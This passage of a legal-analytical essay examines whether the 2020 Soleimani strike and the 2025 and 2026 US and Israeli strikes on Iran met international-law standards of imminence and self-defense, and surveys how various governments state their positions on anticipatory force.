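The public evidence was thin. Trump claimed that Soleimani was targeting four embassies, but his defense secretary, Mark Esper, acknowledged on 12 January that he had seen no evidence of this, according to *License to Kill?*, an article in a student law journal. Ney would not discuss classified information. In July 2021 the Justice Department released its Office of Legal Counsel's memorandum on the strike, *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* (2020), with many passages blacked out. The legible parts repeat the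 claim that Soleimani was "actively developing plans" but describe no plot.

Soleimani clearly had the means to organize an attack, and his record made it easy to believe he intended to. Under the Chatham House Principles, the United States also had to show that further delay would leave it unable to defend itself, and no public evidence suggests that delay would have done so. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, defends a flexible reading that treats imminence as a proxy for necessity, but he still requires a "positively identified future armed attack" that only force can stop. Knowing that a general is making plans does not meet that condition unless the attack he is planning has been identified.

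Even if the plot was real, it is unclear whether killing one commander could have stopped it. The strongest part of the American case was Soleimani's importance. He had led the Quds Force since the late 1990s, and the Justice Department's lawyers called him the "chief executor" of Iran's campaign in the region. But the closer an attack is, the less it usually depends on its planner. If militia crews already had their rockets and their orders, Soleimani's death would probably not have stopped them. Killing him would have done most to disrupt attacks that were still months away, which are the hardest to call imminent. An attack that needed his final order would be an exception, but no official claimed that this was the case.

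The attempt in Yemen, if the press reports are right, also fits a campaign against the Quds Force's leadership better than an operation to stop a single plot. Justice Department lawyers pointed out that Iran's response was limited, as the president's advisers had predicted. This supports the judgment that the strike would not start a war, but it doesn't show whether the strike prevented an attack.

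### Callamard's findings and her critics

Callamard concluded that the strike violated the UN Charter and was also an arbitrary killing under human rights law. Outside an armed conflict, that law permits such a strike only against an imminent threat to life, so under her argument imminence would matter even if Article 51 did not require it. The United States avoids this result by denying that its human rights obligations apply abroad, a position Callamard considered an outlier.

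Some researchers avoid the imminence requirement by arguing that the militia attacks of November and December had begun an armed conflict between Iran and the United States, which made Soleimani an enemy combatant whom American forces could target. Callamard replied that neither government had described itself as at war before the strike, and that the United States declared afterward that it was not "currently engaged in any use of force against Iran". (In 2026 the United States would claim that its conflict with Iran had never ended.) Even if a conflict existed, that alone would not show that the United States had been entitled to start fighting.

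The State Department accused her of "a special kind of intellectual dishonesty", according to the International Bar Association's *UN report*. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found her analysis unconvincing and objected that she had denounced the strike on Twitter within hours. Her post had called the strike "most likely" unlawful, which is a little more careful than the commentator suggested, but it shows that she had taken a view before she investigated. Special rapporteurs report to the United Nations but do not speak for it.

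There are better objections to the report itself. Callamard held that Craft's letter should be the only basis for judging the strike under the Charter. But the Lieber Institute's *The UN Soleimani Report and the U.S. Article 51 Notification* points out that reporting force to the Council and using it lawfully are separate duties, so a state could act lawfully even if it explained itself badly. Callamard also counted five of the dead as Iraqi "civilians" in one passage and as members of Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces in another, and their status matters a good deal to whether the strike on the convoy was lawful.

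She accepted that the United States might have had secret intelligence that Iran controlled Kata'ib Hezbollah and that attacks were imminent, but thought this unlikely because officials had contradicted each other. If such intelligence existed, she argued, the United States should have taken it to the Security Council in a form that protected its sources. That demand is reasonable because the government had chosen to base its public case on intelligence.

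### Iraq's objection

Iraq protested to the Security Council that the strike "amounts to an aggression against the State, Government and people of Iraq". It also called the strike a "flagrant violation" of the terms for American troops' presence in the country, and asked both Iran and the United States to keep their quarrel off its territory. In its *Letter dated 16 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), Iran's Mission to the United Nations replied to Iraqi letters about Iran's own missiles.

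The United States hardly replied to Iraq's point. Craft mentioned Iraqi consent only to explain why American troops were there to fight Islamic State, and that consent did not cover killing an Iranian general or the deputy head of an Iraqi force. *License to Kill?* attributes the unwilling or unable argument to American officials, but neither Craft, the White House notice nor Ney made it. They might have tried to, since Callamard reports that Washington had apparently asked Baghdad in December to control the militias, which would count as the request that Deeks requires. But about two weeks is a short time for a government to take on an armed force of that size, and Deeks developed the test for armed groups, not for another state's visiting general.

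The United States might instead have held Iraq responsible for Kata'ib Hezbollah's rockets, because the group belonged to a force that Iraq had made part of its own army. That would have meant accusing the government that had invited American troops to stay. The United States had clear diplomatic reasons not to make this argument, but its silence left the use of force on Iraqi territory without any stated legal ground, which is probably the weakest part of the American case. Other governments were divided, and some declined to take a position.

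### "Imminent" as a public claim and as a legal one

The word "imminent" helped Trump at home by letting him present the strike as having saved lives and by strengthening his claim that he could act without Congress. The White House described the president's constitutional power in its notice as including protection from a "threat of imminent attack". Waxman observed in *Did Soleimani Pose an Imminent Threat?* that a president has a stronger claim to wide authority when preventing such an attack. He also thought the administration used "imminent" loosely and never explained it.

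American lawyers did not defend the claim of an imminent attack to other governments. They may have lacked the evidence, or they may have preferred a legal ground that was easier to establish. In either case, the episode is weak evidence that states have accepted a wider meaning of "imminent". In her letter, Craft claimed no right to strike before an attack. Ney maintained that such a right exists but thought it irrelevant to this case.

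Dropping the word "imminent" did not make the American position more restrictive. A government that claims an attack is imminent, even loosely, makes a prediction that events or inquiries might contradict, while one that relies on a series of past attacks can keep adding incidents and decide for itself when the series has ended. The Biden administration made the same kind of argument in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 January 2024 from the Permanent Representative* (2024), which reported force "in response to armed attacks" by militias linked to the Revolutionary Guard. A state can nearly always cite some earlier attack by a long-standing enemy, so the main safeguard against abuse is the requirement to show that force now is necessary to prevent the next one. In the Soleimani case, the United States asserted that necessity but kept the evidence for it secret.

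## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

The United States defended the Soleimani strike by pointing to attacks that Iran had already made. In 2025 and 2026, the United States and Israel used the same kind of argument to defend two air campaigns against Iran. Israel added that the Iranian threat was imminent and that Israel had reached the last window of opportunity to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. By April 2026, the State Department was saying that it did not rely on imminence at all and arguing instead that a war with Iran had never stopped.

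### The two campaigns

Israeli aircraft began bombing Iran at about 3:15 a.m. on 13 June 2025. That afternoon, a senior UN official told the Security Council's *9936th meeting* (2025) that more than 200 aircraft had hit some 100 targets, including the uranium enrichment complex at Natanz. Iranian state media reported the deaths of at least four generals and three nuclear scientists. On 12 June, the governing board of the IAEA had found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that no nuclear material goes into weapons. Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet in Oman that weekend.

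Iran answered with drones and ballistic missiles. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. Iran's health ministry had counted 430 dead by 21 June, according to the United Nations, and Israel later put its own dead at 31.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at American bases and at Gulf states that had stayed out of the war. By late March nearly 2,000 people had died across the region, according to D’Alessandra (2026), *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*. She groups the Trump administration's public reasons for the war under protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime and self-defense. In its letters to the Security Council, the United States relied only on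 self-defense.

### What Israel claimed in June 2025

Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador, told the UN Security Council on 13 June 2025 that Israel had launched a "pre-emptive military operation". He did not cite Article 51 or use the word "imminent", although the Israeli military had announced an imminent threat that day. He pointed to Iranian leaders' promises to destroy Israel and to a clock in a Tehran square that counts down to Israel's destruction. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, and bombs normally use about 90 percent. Danon claimed that Iran could have made enough material for several bombs within days, and he asked whether the world had expected Israel to wait until one was on a missile.

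Iran's ambassador had just reminded the Council that it had unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. But Danon had a stronger case than Israel had in 1981. Osirak had not started up, whereas Iran already had a large stock of highly enriched uranium and had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024.

Danon also made an allegation that fits the ordinary meaning of "imminent" much better. He said Israeli intelligence had uncovered a joint plan by Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas, "nearing execution", to launch missiles from five countries and then send fighters across Israel's borders. Under the Chatham House Principles, good evidence of such a plan would have justified strikes on the launchers and commanders, without any theory about nuclear weapons. Danon gave no date or details. The State of Israel's *Operation "Rising Lion" and the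 Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025), a working paper circulated that September, cited captured documents that showed a plan to destroy Israel "in the foreseeable future", which is a much weaker claim.

Four days after the first strikes, Israel sent the Council its written justification, a letter from the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, which Danon (2025) forwarded in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. This time Israel called the threat "existential and imminent", and Sa'ar described the operation as "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He did not cite Article 51 either. Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, takes the delay as a sign that Israel knew it was not responding to an armed attack. That may read too much into the delay, since Sa'ar plainly claimed to be defending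 Israel.

More importantly, the Chatham House Principles allow a state to act at its last chance to defend itself against an *attack*, while Sa'ar described the last chance to stop Iran from *acquiring a weapon*. The two amount to the same thing only if Iran would use a bomb once it had one, or if nobody could stop it from doing so later. Sa'ar asserted that Iranian nuclear weapons would be "aimed against the State of Israel", but Iran could aim weapons at Israel without deciding to fire them.

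Sa'ar also mentioned an "ongoing armed conflict" in a paragraph about how Israel was choosing its targets. By September Israel was leading with that argument and claimed to have launched the operation "in the context of" the conflict. Much as in the Soleimani case, the emphasis shifted toward past events after the first explanation drew criticism.

### The American letter of 27 June 2025

In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), acting head of mission Dorothy Shea reported the American strikes and claimed collective self-defense of Israel. She described the strikes as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". She recounted decades of Iranian hostility and wrote that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would never use a bomb, but she did not use the word "imminent".

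Collective self-defense gives a state only the right its ally has, so the letter's case could be no stronger than Israel's. Shea referred to "a campaign of armed attacks" over almost 47 years, including Iran's missile attacks in 2024. In Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran* (2025), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who had helped draft such letters, objected that Shea had not identified the attack the United States was answering. He also pointed out that Iran fired its missiles in 2024 after Israel killed Iranian officials in Damascus and a Hamas official in Tehran, and that the American bombs hit enrichment plants, not missiles.

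The mismatch between the attacks and the targets is a serious problem. Israel's provocation is a smaller one, because its killings were over when Iran replied, and the Iranian barrages look like reprisals by the standard that Callamard applied to both sides in 2020. So Israel can fairly claim that Iran attacked it in 2024. But Israel struck back inside Iran both times, as its own working paper records. To use force again months later, it needed evidence of a further attack, as the United States needed after bombing Kata'ib Hezbollah.

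Xu argues that Iran's missile strikes on Israeli cities after 13 June did not give the United States an easier self-defense argument if Israel had attacked unlawfully. In that case, Iran was defending itself, and an aggressor cannot claim self-defense against its victim's response. She accepts that Iran committed war crimes if it deliberately struck civilians. On the usual view, such strikes violate the jus in bello but do not make an unlawful Israeli campaign lawful.

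Shea also wrote that the United States had "exhausted" peaceful measures, but Israel had attacked two days before the sixth round of talks was due. On 16 June, six days before the American strikes, President Trump told reporters that Iran was basically at the negotiating table and wanted a deal. Finucane added that the two sides were arguing over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, whereas Shea had implied that Iran had refused to stay at civilian levels. A government can reasonably give up on slow talks, but Israel's attack interrupted these while Trump still thought they might succeed.

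### The best case for June 2025

The case for the June 2025 strikes is stronger than either government's letter made it. Iran could launch a missile without first massing troops, and the missile would reach Israel within minutes. Israel is small, and a few nuclear warheads could kill a large part of its population. Iran's leaders had promised for decades to destroy Israel and had recently shown that they would fire on it directly. The IAEA could not verify that Iran had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons.

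Israel also says that Iranian experts were working on neutron initiators, which start a bomb's chain reaction, and on the systems that set off the surrounding explosives. It says they were modelling nuclear explosions on computers and that Iran was trying to spread the work across many sites. If Iran had moved its uranium to places that Israel could not find or reach, later air strikes would not have helped, and Israel would have had to rely on deterrence.

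This is a respectable version of the last-window argument because Iran's own actions were closing the window. Unlike the bomb planner's move to town for the winter, dispersing bomb components is a step toward making an attack possible. Of Bethlehem's five considerations, Israel could cite the scale of the possible attack, the pattern of earlier attacks and the lack of a better opportunity later, but immediacy and probability would count against it. His principles also concerned armed groups rather than states.

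The technical evidence is all about building a weapon, which weakens Israel's case. Danon's estimate of "within days" was for producing the uranium. Iran would still have had to make a working warhead and fit it to a missile, and Israel's own paper says that Iran's missiles could carry one only "when adjusted". Iran's leaders would then have had to order its use against a country that Iran's ambassador, speaking the same day, accused of having undeclared weapons of mass destruction. As evidence that they would do so, Israel relied on speeches and on the conventional barrages of 2024. Adil Haque, an American professor of international law whom Xu quotes, answered that "vile statements" are not an armed attack. Such statements are some evidence of intent, but much weaker than an order or a preparation to fire.

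Defenders of the strikes can reply that an attack of this size does not need to be likely to justify force. A 1 percent chance of a strike that kills a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, far more than the reported deaths by 21 June. The ethical argument is hard to dismiss, but as a legal rule it would permit too much. It would have allowed the United States to bomb China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and it would let Iran make the same calculation about Israel. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a preventive strike makes the target more determined to build a bomb.

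Later events cast some doubt on whether this was a last window. Israel claimed that the strikes would "substantially delay" an Iranian bomb, while early American intelligence assessments reported by Xu put the delay at months. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Although it would be unfair to judge Israel by what it learned later, its planners knew beforehand that bombs might not destroy a stockpile that Iran could move, and necessity requires some reason to think that force will work.

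The June 2025 strikes therefore fail the Chatham House test unless Israel has much better evidence that Iran meant to attack. Their legality is arguable under Bethlehem's list, but that reflects the list's breadth as much as the strength of Israel's case. The alternative justification, that Israel was responding to an Iranian campaign that had never ended, became the main American argument in 2026.

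### How the 2026 argument works

Ambassador Michael Waltz reported the new campaign in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He called the campaign "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that Shea had described the year before. Unlike her, he claimed individual as well as collective self-defense. He wrote that any analysis of the threat's "imminence, gravity and scope" had to consider decades of Iranian conduct, but he did not claim an attack was imminent.

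The full argument came six weeks later from Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, in the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), dated 21 April. He also added that Israel had asked for American help, which the ICJ requires for collective self-defense and which neither letter had mentioned. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Iran attacked the United States and Israel for years, directly and through militias, so both were in an armed conflict with it before February 2026.
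2. Such a conflict ends only when the parties decide to stop fighting and do so, or when military operations close so completely that nobody expects them to resume.
3. The ceasefire of June 2025 did neither, so the conflict went on.
4. A state in an ongoing conflict need not show a new imminent attack before each operation, and need not apply necessity and proportionality again.

Rubinstein argued that the campaign of 28 February was only the next operation in an old war, and he expressly declined to rest the case on "a theory of imminence". On this view, it does not matter how close an Iranian attack was. His claim goes further than the American one in 2020, when the White House and Ney argued that past attacks justified a response, but Ney still required the response to be necessary.

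Rubinstein nevertheless argued in a footnote that a state need not wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile "ready to launch". He wrote that the last effective opportunity to protect civilians from a nuclear attack by Iran "or other rogue regime" would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon". The footnote closely resembles the 2002 Strategy, both in the phrase "rogue regime" and in the judgment that a certain kind of government cannot be trusted with such a weapon. Its reasoning would justify the attack on Osirak, which the United States voted to condemn. Rubinstein did not base the legal case for the war on this argument, which limits its value as evidence of American *opinio juris*, but other governments can now cite it against the United States.

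Rubinstein cites Bethlehem in another footnote, to a sentence listing what a lawyer should consider in judging imminence: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the danger of the missiles that carry them, the conduct of the state concerned and the likelihood of later opportunities to reduce the threat. Unlike Bethlehem's list, Rubinstein's leaves out both the immediacy of the threat and the probability of an attack. He does let policy makers weigh a government's repeated threats to destroy another state, which bears on probability.

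He did not explain why principles written for armed groups should apply to a state. Iran has cities, ports and an oil industry to lose, and it had spent much of the previous year negotiating.

### Egan's sentence and its limits

Rubinstein cites Brian Egan's April 2016 speech as authority for the fourth step. Egan said that, in the American view, a state that had "lawfully resorted to force in self-defense against a particular armed group" need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before each later action, "provided that hostilities have not ended".

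Rubinstein asserted, without citing anything, that this sentence "applies equally" against a state. He also extended it from imminence to necessity and proportionality, which Egan had not mentioned. In Just Security, Finucane countered by quoting the Obama administration's 2016 legal framework, under which necessity and proportionality still limit self-defense in an ongoing conflict when force could affect "the rights of other States". The drafters were probably thinking of countries where the United States was fighting armed groups, so the passage does not settle whether these limits also protect an enemy state. But it shows that the administration did not believe an ongoing conflict removed them altogether.

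Egan's sentence also made more sense for Islamic State, the enemy he had in mind. The group was fighting almost daily in 2016 and nobody expected a truce with it, so requiring a new finding of imminence before every air strike would have been pointless. Iran, by contrast, had stopped shooting at the United States and Israel in June 2025, and Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country between then and February 2026.

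### Two bodies of law

Finucane's main objection is that Rubinstein confused the jus in bello with the jus ad bellum. Lawyers ask whether an armed conflict exists to determine whether the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners and civilians, and they set the threshold very low so that this protection starts early. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), from which Rubinstein took his test for when a conflict ends, has suggested that the capture of a single soldier can start one. The ICRC deliberately takes no position on who was entitled to fight. If its test also governed the right to attack, a state could launch an air campaign against a government holding one of its soldiers without any new justification.

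*An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of Russia and Ukraine, which had been in an armed conflict since 2014. Nobody concludes that Russia therefore needed no new justification to invade in February 2022. The example is strong, but Egan's wording partly answers it because his rule covers only a state that *lawfully* resorted to force in the first place, which Russia had not done in 2014.

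But the same condition is a problem for Rubinstein, who had to show when the United States and Israel lawfully entered their conflicts with Iran. He wrote that the conflict had lasted "for years and, at the very least, since June 2025". If it began in June 2025, Israel and the United States started it, and the 2026 campaign is no more lawful than the strikes of that month. If it began earlier, he needed an earlier attack attributable to Iran. He cited more than 100 attacks on Americans in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, by Iran's Revolutionary Guard and allied militias, and claimed that Iran had directed or joined some of them, but did not identify which ones. The United States had also stated after the Soleimani strike that it was not then using force against Iran, which is hard to reconcile with a continuous war.

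### Did the ceasefire end anything?

The American government had repeatedly called the June 2025 war over. Trump announced its "Official END", and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "the end of the 12-day war". In October the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight that the president had ended. Rubinstein nevertheless wrote that the parties had made no "unilateral declarations concerning an end to hostilities", which is at best a very narrow description of the record.

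He has a better argument on the facts. A ceasefire isn't a peace treaty, and the United Nations' *Diplomacy, Dialogue, Verification Remain Best Option* (2025) described this one as having "brought a pause to recent hostilities". Rubinstein noted that all three governments went on planning for another round of fighting. Since that round came, it would be odd to claim that peace had been secure. Finucane could accept all of this, and even that the Geneva Conventions applied throughout, because he thinks an existing conflict does not affect whether a state has the right to start bombing again.

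The theory of a continuing conflict also creates other problems for the United States. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president sixty days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorized, and a conflict that had run since June 2025 would have passed that limit long before February 2026. Under the same theory, Iran could have fired on American bases in January 2026 without a new justification, calling the attack a continuation of its defense against the June strikes. Each country would call the other the original aggressor, and the ceasefire would have protected neither from attack.

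### The defense by Corn, Watkin and Dunlap

Several former military lawyers defended the campaign on similar grounds and addressed the right to use force more directly. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general who teaches at Duke, collected their arguments in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* in March 2026. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, both law professors, argued that Iranian attacks had triggered a right of self-defense that continues "until Iran's willingness or capacity to continue such aggression ends". Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior military lawyer, thought the hostilities formed one whole, so it was unrealistic to judge each attack separately.

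This argument has merit, because a country under sustained attack should not have to justify self-defense again before every sortie, and an attacker should not gain immunity by pausing between attacks. But even the International Law Association's committee, which allowed force against an enemy that has only paused, ruled out an all-out war to destroy it, and Corn and Kittrie's formula sets hardly any limit short of that. Under their formula, the right to use force lasts until the enemy loses either its willingness or its capacity to do harm. Hostile governments seldom lose the willingness, and no state of Iran's size loses all its capacity, so the right could last as long as the Islamic Republic does.

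They are close to Yoram Dinstein, who thought that a state fighting a war of self-defense could continue until it had "utterly crushed" the enemy. He was strict about when such a war may begin, which makes his permissiveness about its end easier to accept. Dunlap is much less strict about the beginning. He combined the ICJ's finding that arming and training rebels is a use of force with the American view that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defense. On that basis, Iran's supplies to the militias might be enough by themselves to justify a war of self-defense. But the Court held in the same judgment that such supplies are not an armed attack and so do not trigger self-defense.

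Xu quotes a workable middle position that Michael Schmitt proposed in 2025. Schmitt accepted that the right of self-defense continues while hostilities are "relatively uninterrupted" and further operations are foreseeable. But when the nature of the conflict changes significantly after "a relative lull in the fighting", he thought it appropriate to ask again whether force has a basis and is necessary and proportionate. He was referring to the shift to striking Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The 2026 campaign fits his description more clearly, because it followed eight months of ceasefire and its targets had widened from nuclear sites to Iran's leadership, navy and missile industry. So even someone who accepts that the conflict never ended has good reason to demand a new justification for the February 2026 strikes.

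### Why 2026 was harder to defend

One could therefore accept Israel's case in June 2025 and consistently reject the American case in 2026. The earlier case depended on evidence that Iran was close to a bomb. In September 2025 the State of Israel wrote that it had achieved its aim of "neutralizing the imminent, existential threat", but added that Iran had not given up its ambitions. Shortly before the 2026 war the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Iran was "not enriching right now". The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation". Rubinstein chose not to argue imminence, which suggests that he knew how hard it would be to prove.

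Dunlap did try to prove it. Thirteen years earlier he had concluded that the evidence did not justify a strike on Iran's nuclear program, but he now thought the facts were stronger. He thought lawyers had also stopped treating imminence as mainly a matter of time, and cited Holder's speech, the Obama administration's 2016 report and the *Tallinn Manual*. He also relied on Rubio's warning that within a year to 18 months Iran would cross a "line of immunity", when it would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it.

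That window is further from an attack than Israel's was. Iran would build conventional missiles to shield a nuclear program, resume the program, make a weapon and then perhaps use it. Thomas Oakley's idea of "strategic immunity" would give this argument some legal weight, but it also requires a reason to believe that an attack would follow. Dunlap also observed that the June strikes had weakened Iran's air defenses and that Iran was trying to buy new ones from China and Russia. This explains why February was a good time to bomb, but it also counts slightly against the claim that Iran was about to start a war, since a government with weak air defenses has a strong reason to put one off.

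Waltz wrote that the United States had again tried and exhausted peaceful measures, but Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. Rubinstein answered, correctly, that failed talks do not extinguish a right of self-defense, but assumed that the right existed and that the talks had failed.

Proportionality may be the hardest requirement to meet. Shea could at least claim in 2025 that the United States had attacked only the nuclear program. Rubinstein argued that a state facing repeated attacks may use enough force "to decisively end the conflict", and he quoted an earlier legal adviser's view that proportionate force may include what is needed to deter future attacks. By that test, any war that removes an enemy government would be proportionate. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel reportedly chose the date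 because they had an opportunity to kill Khamenei. That was a closing window, but a chance to kill a leader is not evidence that his country is about to attack.

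## Which states accept a wider standard and which reject it

The United States and Israel could not change customary international law by attacking Iran unless other governments accepted the change, and most governments have never explained how early they think a state may strike. When they do comment, they are usually reacting to a strike by an ally or an enemy, which makes it hard to tell their view of the law from their loyalties. The most useful statements are the ones governments made in general terms, with no particular strike to defend or condemn.

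### Mexico's meeting in February 2021

The largest collection of such statements comes from an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session that Security Council members can open to any state. Mexico, then an elected member, convened it on 24 February 2021 to discuss whether Article 51 allows force against an armed group on another state's territory without that state's consent. Mexico's *Chair’s summary of the Arria-formula meeting of the Security Council* (2021) lists 33 other states that spoke and concludes that there was "as yet, no common view".

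Adil Haque sorted all 34 speakers by position in Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021). Brazil, China, Mexico and Sri Lanka rejected self-defense against non-state actors outright. Austria would allow it only where the host state had completely lost control of the area. Nine states claimed a broad right to it: Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Haque found seven others ambiguous, including France, India and Russia. The remaining 13 did not address the question or gave no usable answer. Haque agrees with the four states that rejected it, and this might have influenced how he sorted the unclear cases, but he quotes enough of the statements for readers to check.

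Germany, Israel and South Africa did not speak. Kenya and Tunisia were the only African speakers, and Haque counted both among the 13. The meeting therefore produced no clear African position, although armed groups operate outside government control in several African states.

The totals are also weak evidence of governments' views on imminence, because a government can reject strikes without the host's consent and still accept a first strike against another state. Finding their views on timing requires looking at their passing remarks and at other documents.

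### What governments have said about timing

Mexico has set out the strictest position in the most detail. In a position paper circulated at the United Nations, Mexico (2025) required "a prior armed attack" and called pre-emptive self-defense "clearly illegal". The paper overstates parts of its case. Mexico cited Kofi Annan's High-level Panel as having strong reservations about anticipatory force, but the panel accepted such force against imminent attacks. Mexico also cited *Armed Activities* as forbidding force against armed groups abroad without consent, but the International Court of Justice expressly left that question open in that case. These mistakes weaken the paper's legal argument but don't make it less reliable as evidence of Mexico's views.

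In his *Statement on right to self-defense, UNSC Arria Meeting* (2021), Iran's ambassador, Takht Ravanchi, accepted that the right to self-defense is "inherent" but insisted that a state may exercise it only "if an armed attack occurs". He cited the American explanation for killing Soleimani as an example of abuse.

China, Brazil and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, take restrictive but less specific positions. China told the 2021 meeting that no state should use force arbitrarily "in the name of 'preventive self-defence'", which leaves open whether a state may act against an attack that is days away. Brazil's categorical statement was about consent rather than imminence. At its 2016 summit the Movement declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". The African Union's 2005 common position would allow force only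 under Article 51 and the Union's own treaty, but that does not settle what Article 51 allows.

Several governments accept force against an imminent attack without widening the meaning of "imminent". Estonia and the Netherlands took this position in 2021. The Dutch also allowed a state "some margin of appreciation" in deciding whether an attack has ended or only paused, a much narrower position than the American claim that a conflict with Iran had continued through eight months of ceasefire. A 2019 French defense ministry paper on cyber operations accepts force against an attack that is imminent, certain and serious enough, but rejects preventive self-defense. Such papers are useful because governments usually write them without a particular strike in mind.

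India also accepts striking first. *Upholding the collective security system of the UN Charter* (Naidu, 2021), India's statement to the meeting, defended a "pre-emptive strike" on an armed group abroad when the group's attack is imminent. But it listed three conditions: the group has attacked repeatedly, the host state is unwilling to act, and the host state actively supports the group. Haque thinks India probably meant all three to apply together. If so, India's rule would allow strikes in states that sponsor terrorism, but not in a state whose weak government is trying to stop the group.

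Britain and Australia judge imminence by context, as their attorneys general set out in speeches in 2017. Australia repeated this position in a 2019 paper on cyber operations. The United States adopted the same list of contextual factors in 2016 but has since gone further. In 2021 it cited necessity and proportionality but not imminence, and in April 2026 the State Department argued that no new imminent attack was required in an ongoing conflict. Israel has also gone further. In June 2025 it treated the last chance to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon as a ground for force.

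| Position on timing | Government | Main statement | Force against armed groups without the host's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An armed attack must come first | Mexico | Position paper, January 2025 | Rejects |
| | Iran | Statement at the Arria meeting, February 2021 | Did not address |
| Restrictive, but unclear on imminent attack | China | Statement at the Arria meeting, February 2021 | Rejects |
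| | Brazil | Statement at the Arria meeting, February 2021 | Rejects |
| | Non-Aligned Movement | Summit statement, September 2016 | Not specifically addressed |
| | African Union | Common position, 2005 | Not specifically addressed |
| Accepts force against an imminent attack | Netherlands | Statement at the Arria meeting, February 2021 | Accepts if the host is unwilling or unable |
| | France | Cyber paper, 2019 | Exceptional cases in 2019, possibly wider in 2021 |
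| | India | Statement at the Arria meeting, February 2021 | Accepts, probably only if the host sponsors the group |
| Judges imminence by context | United Kingdom | Attorney general's speech, January 2017 | Accepts |
| | Australia | Attorney-general's lecture, April 2017 | Accepts if the host is unwilling or unable |
| Claims more | United States | Speech, April 2016; State Department memorandum, April 2026 | Accepts if the host is unwilling or unable |
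| | Israel | Letter to the Security Council, June 2025 | Accepts |
| No settled position on timing | Germany | Letter to the Security Council, December 2015 | Accepts where the group controls territory |
| | Russia | Statement at the Arria meeting, February 2021 | Must ask a cooperative host for consent |
| | South Africa | No clear general statement | Disputed |

States do not always act in line with these statements, and may apply a looser standard to their own strikes than to those of others. Russia told the 2021 meeting that poor relations with a host government did not excuse a state from seeking its consent. A year later it invaded Ukraine, and in May 2022 President Putin described the invasion as a pre-emptive response to aggression. Pakistan claimed in 2021 that it had refrained from attacking armed groups abroad without consent. In January 2024 Iran bombed what it called a terrorist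 base in Pakistan, and Pakistan bombed targets in Iran two days later.

### Counting support for the unwilling or unable test

Published counts of the states that accept the test vary widely, mostly because the people counting disagreed about what to treat as acceptance.

Opinio Juris' *The Absence of Practice Supporting the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (February 2015) found only two states cited as official supporters, the United States and Britain. Opinio Juris' *A "Broad Consensus" — of Between Two and Four States* (September 2015) mocked the claim that the test had wide support. This count includes only governments that have formally endorsed the test. Ashley Deeks had also counted Jordan, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates because they had bombed Islamic State in Syria. Opinio Juris' *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the "Unwilling or Unable" Test?* (2014) objected that all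 four belong to the Arab League, which formally rejected the test in 2006 over Israel's war against Hezbollah. That objection seems right, because a government can join a bombing campaign without accepting all its allies' legal theories.

The most cited count is *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, which Elena Chachko and Deeks published in October 2016. They sorted governments by what they had said and done:

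- ten endorsed the test explicitly (the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel)
- three endorsed it implicitly (Belgium, Iran and South Africa)
- nine were ambiguous
- four objected (Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela)

This covers 26 of the 193 members of the United Nations, and the 13 supporters make up about 7 percent of the membership.

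Brunnée and Toope checked these classifications and thought them too generous. Germany and Belgium had offered a narrower test based on control of territory. The Czech government had questioned whether the test was part of customary law, and Russia had backed away from it over Syria. Britain had left the phrase out of its letters to the Security Council. That left the United States and "arguably" Britain, with Australia and Israel as their clearest supporters. They also found that when the US government cited three letters as evidence of state practice in December 2016, it attributed a Canadian letter to France.

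Chachko and Deeks's count is somewhat dated, because the Netherlands stated the formula as its own position in 2021 and Belgium dropped its condition about territory. The counts differ most on states whose support is only implicit. South Africa is listed as a supporter only because Chachko and Deeks inferred its support. Iran's inclusion fits poorly with its 2021 warning against reinterpreting Article 51, although its raids on Kurdish groups in Iraq give some reason to include it.

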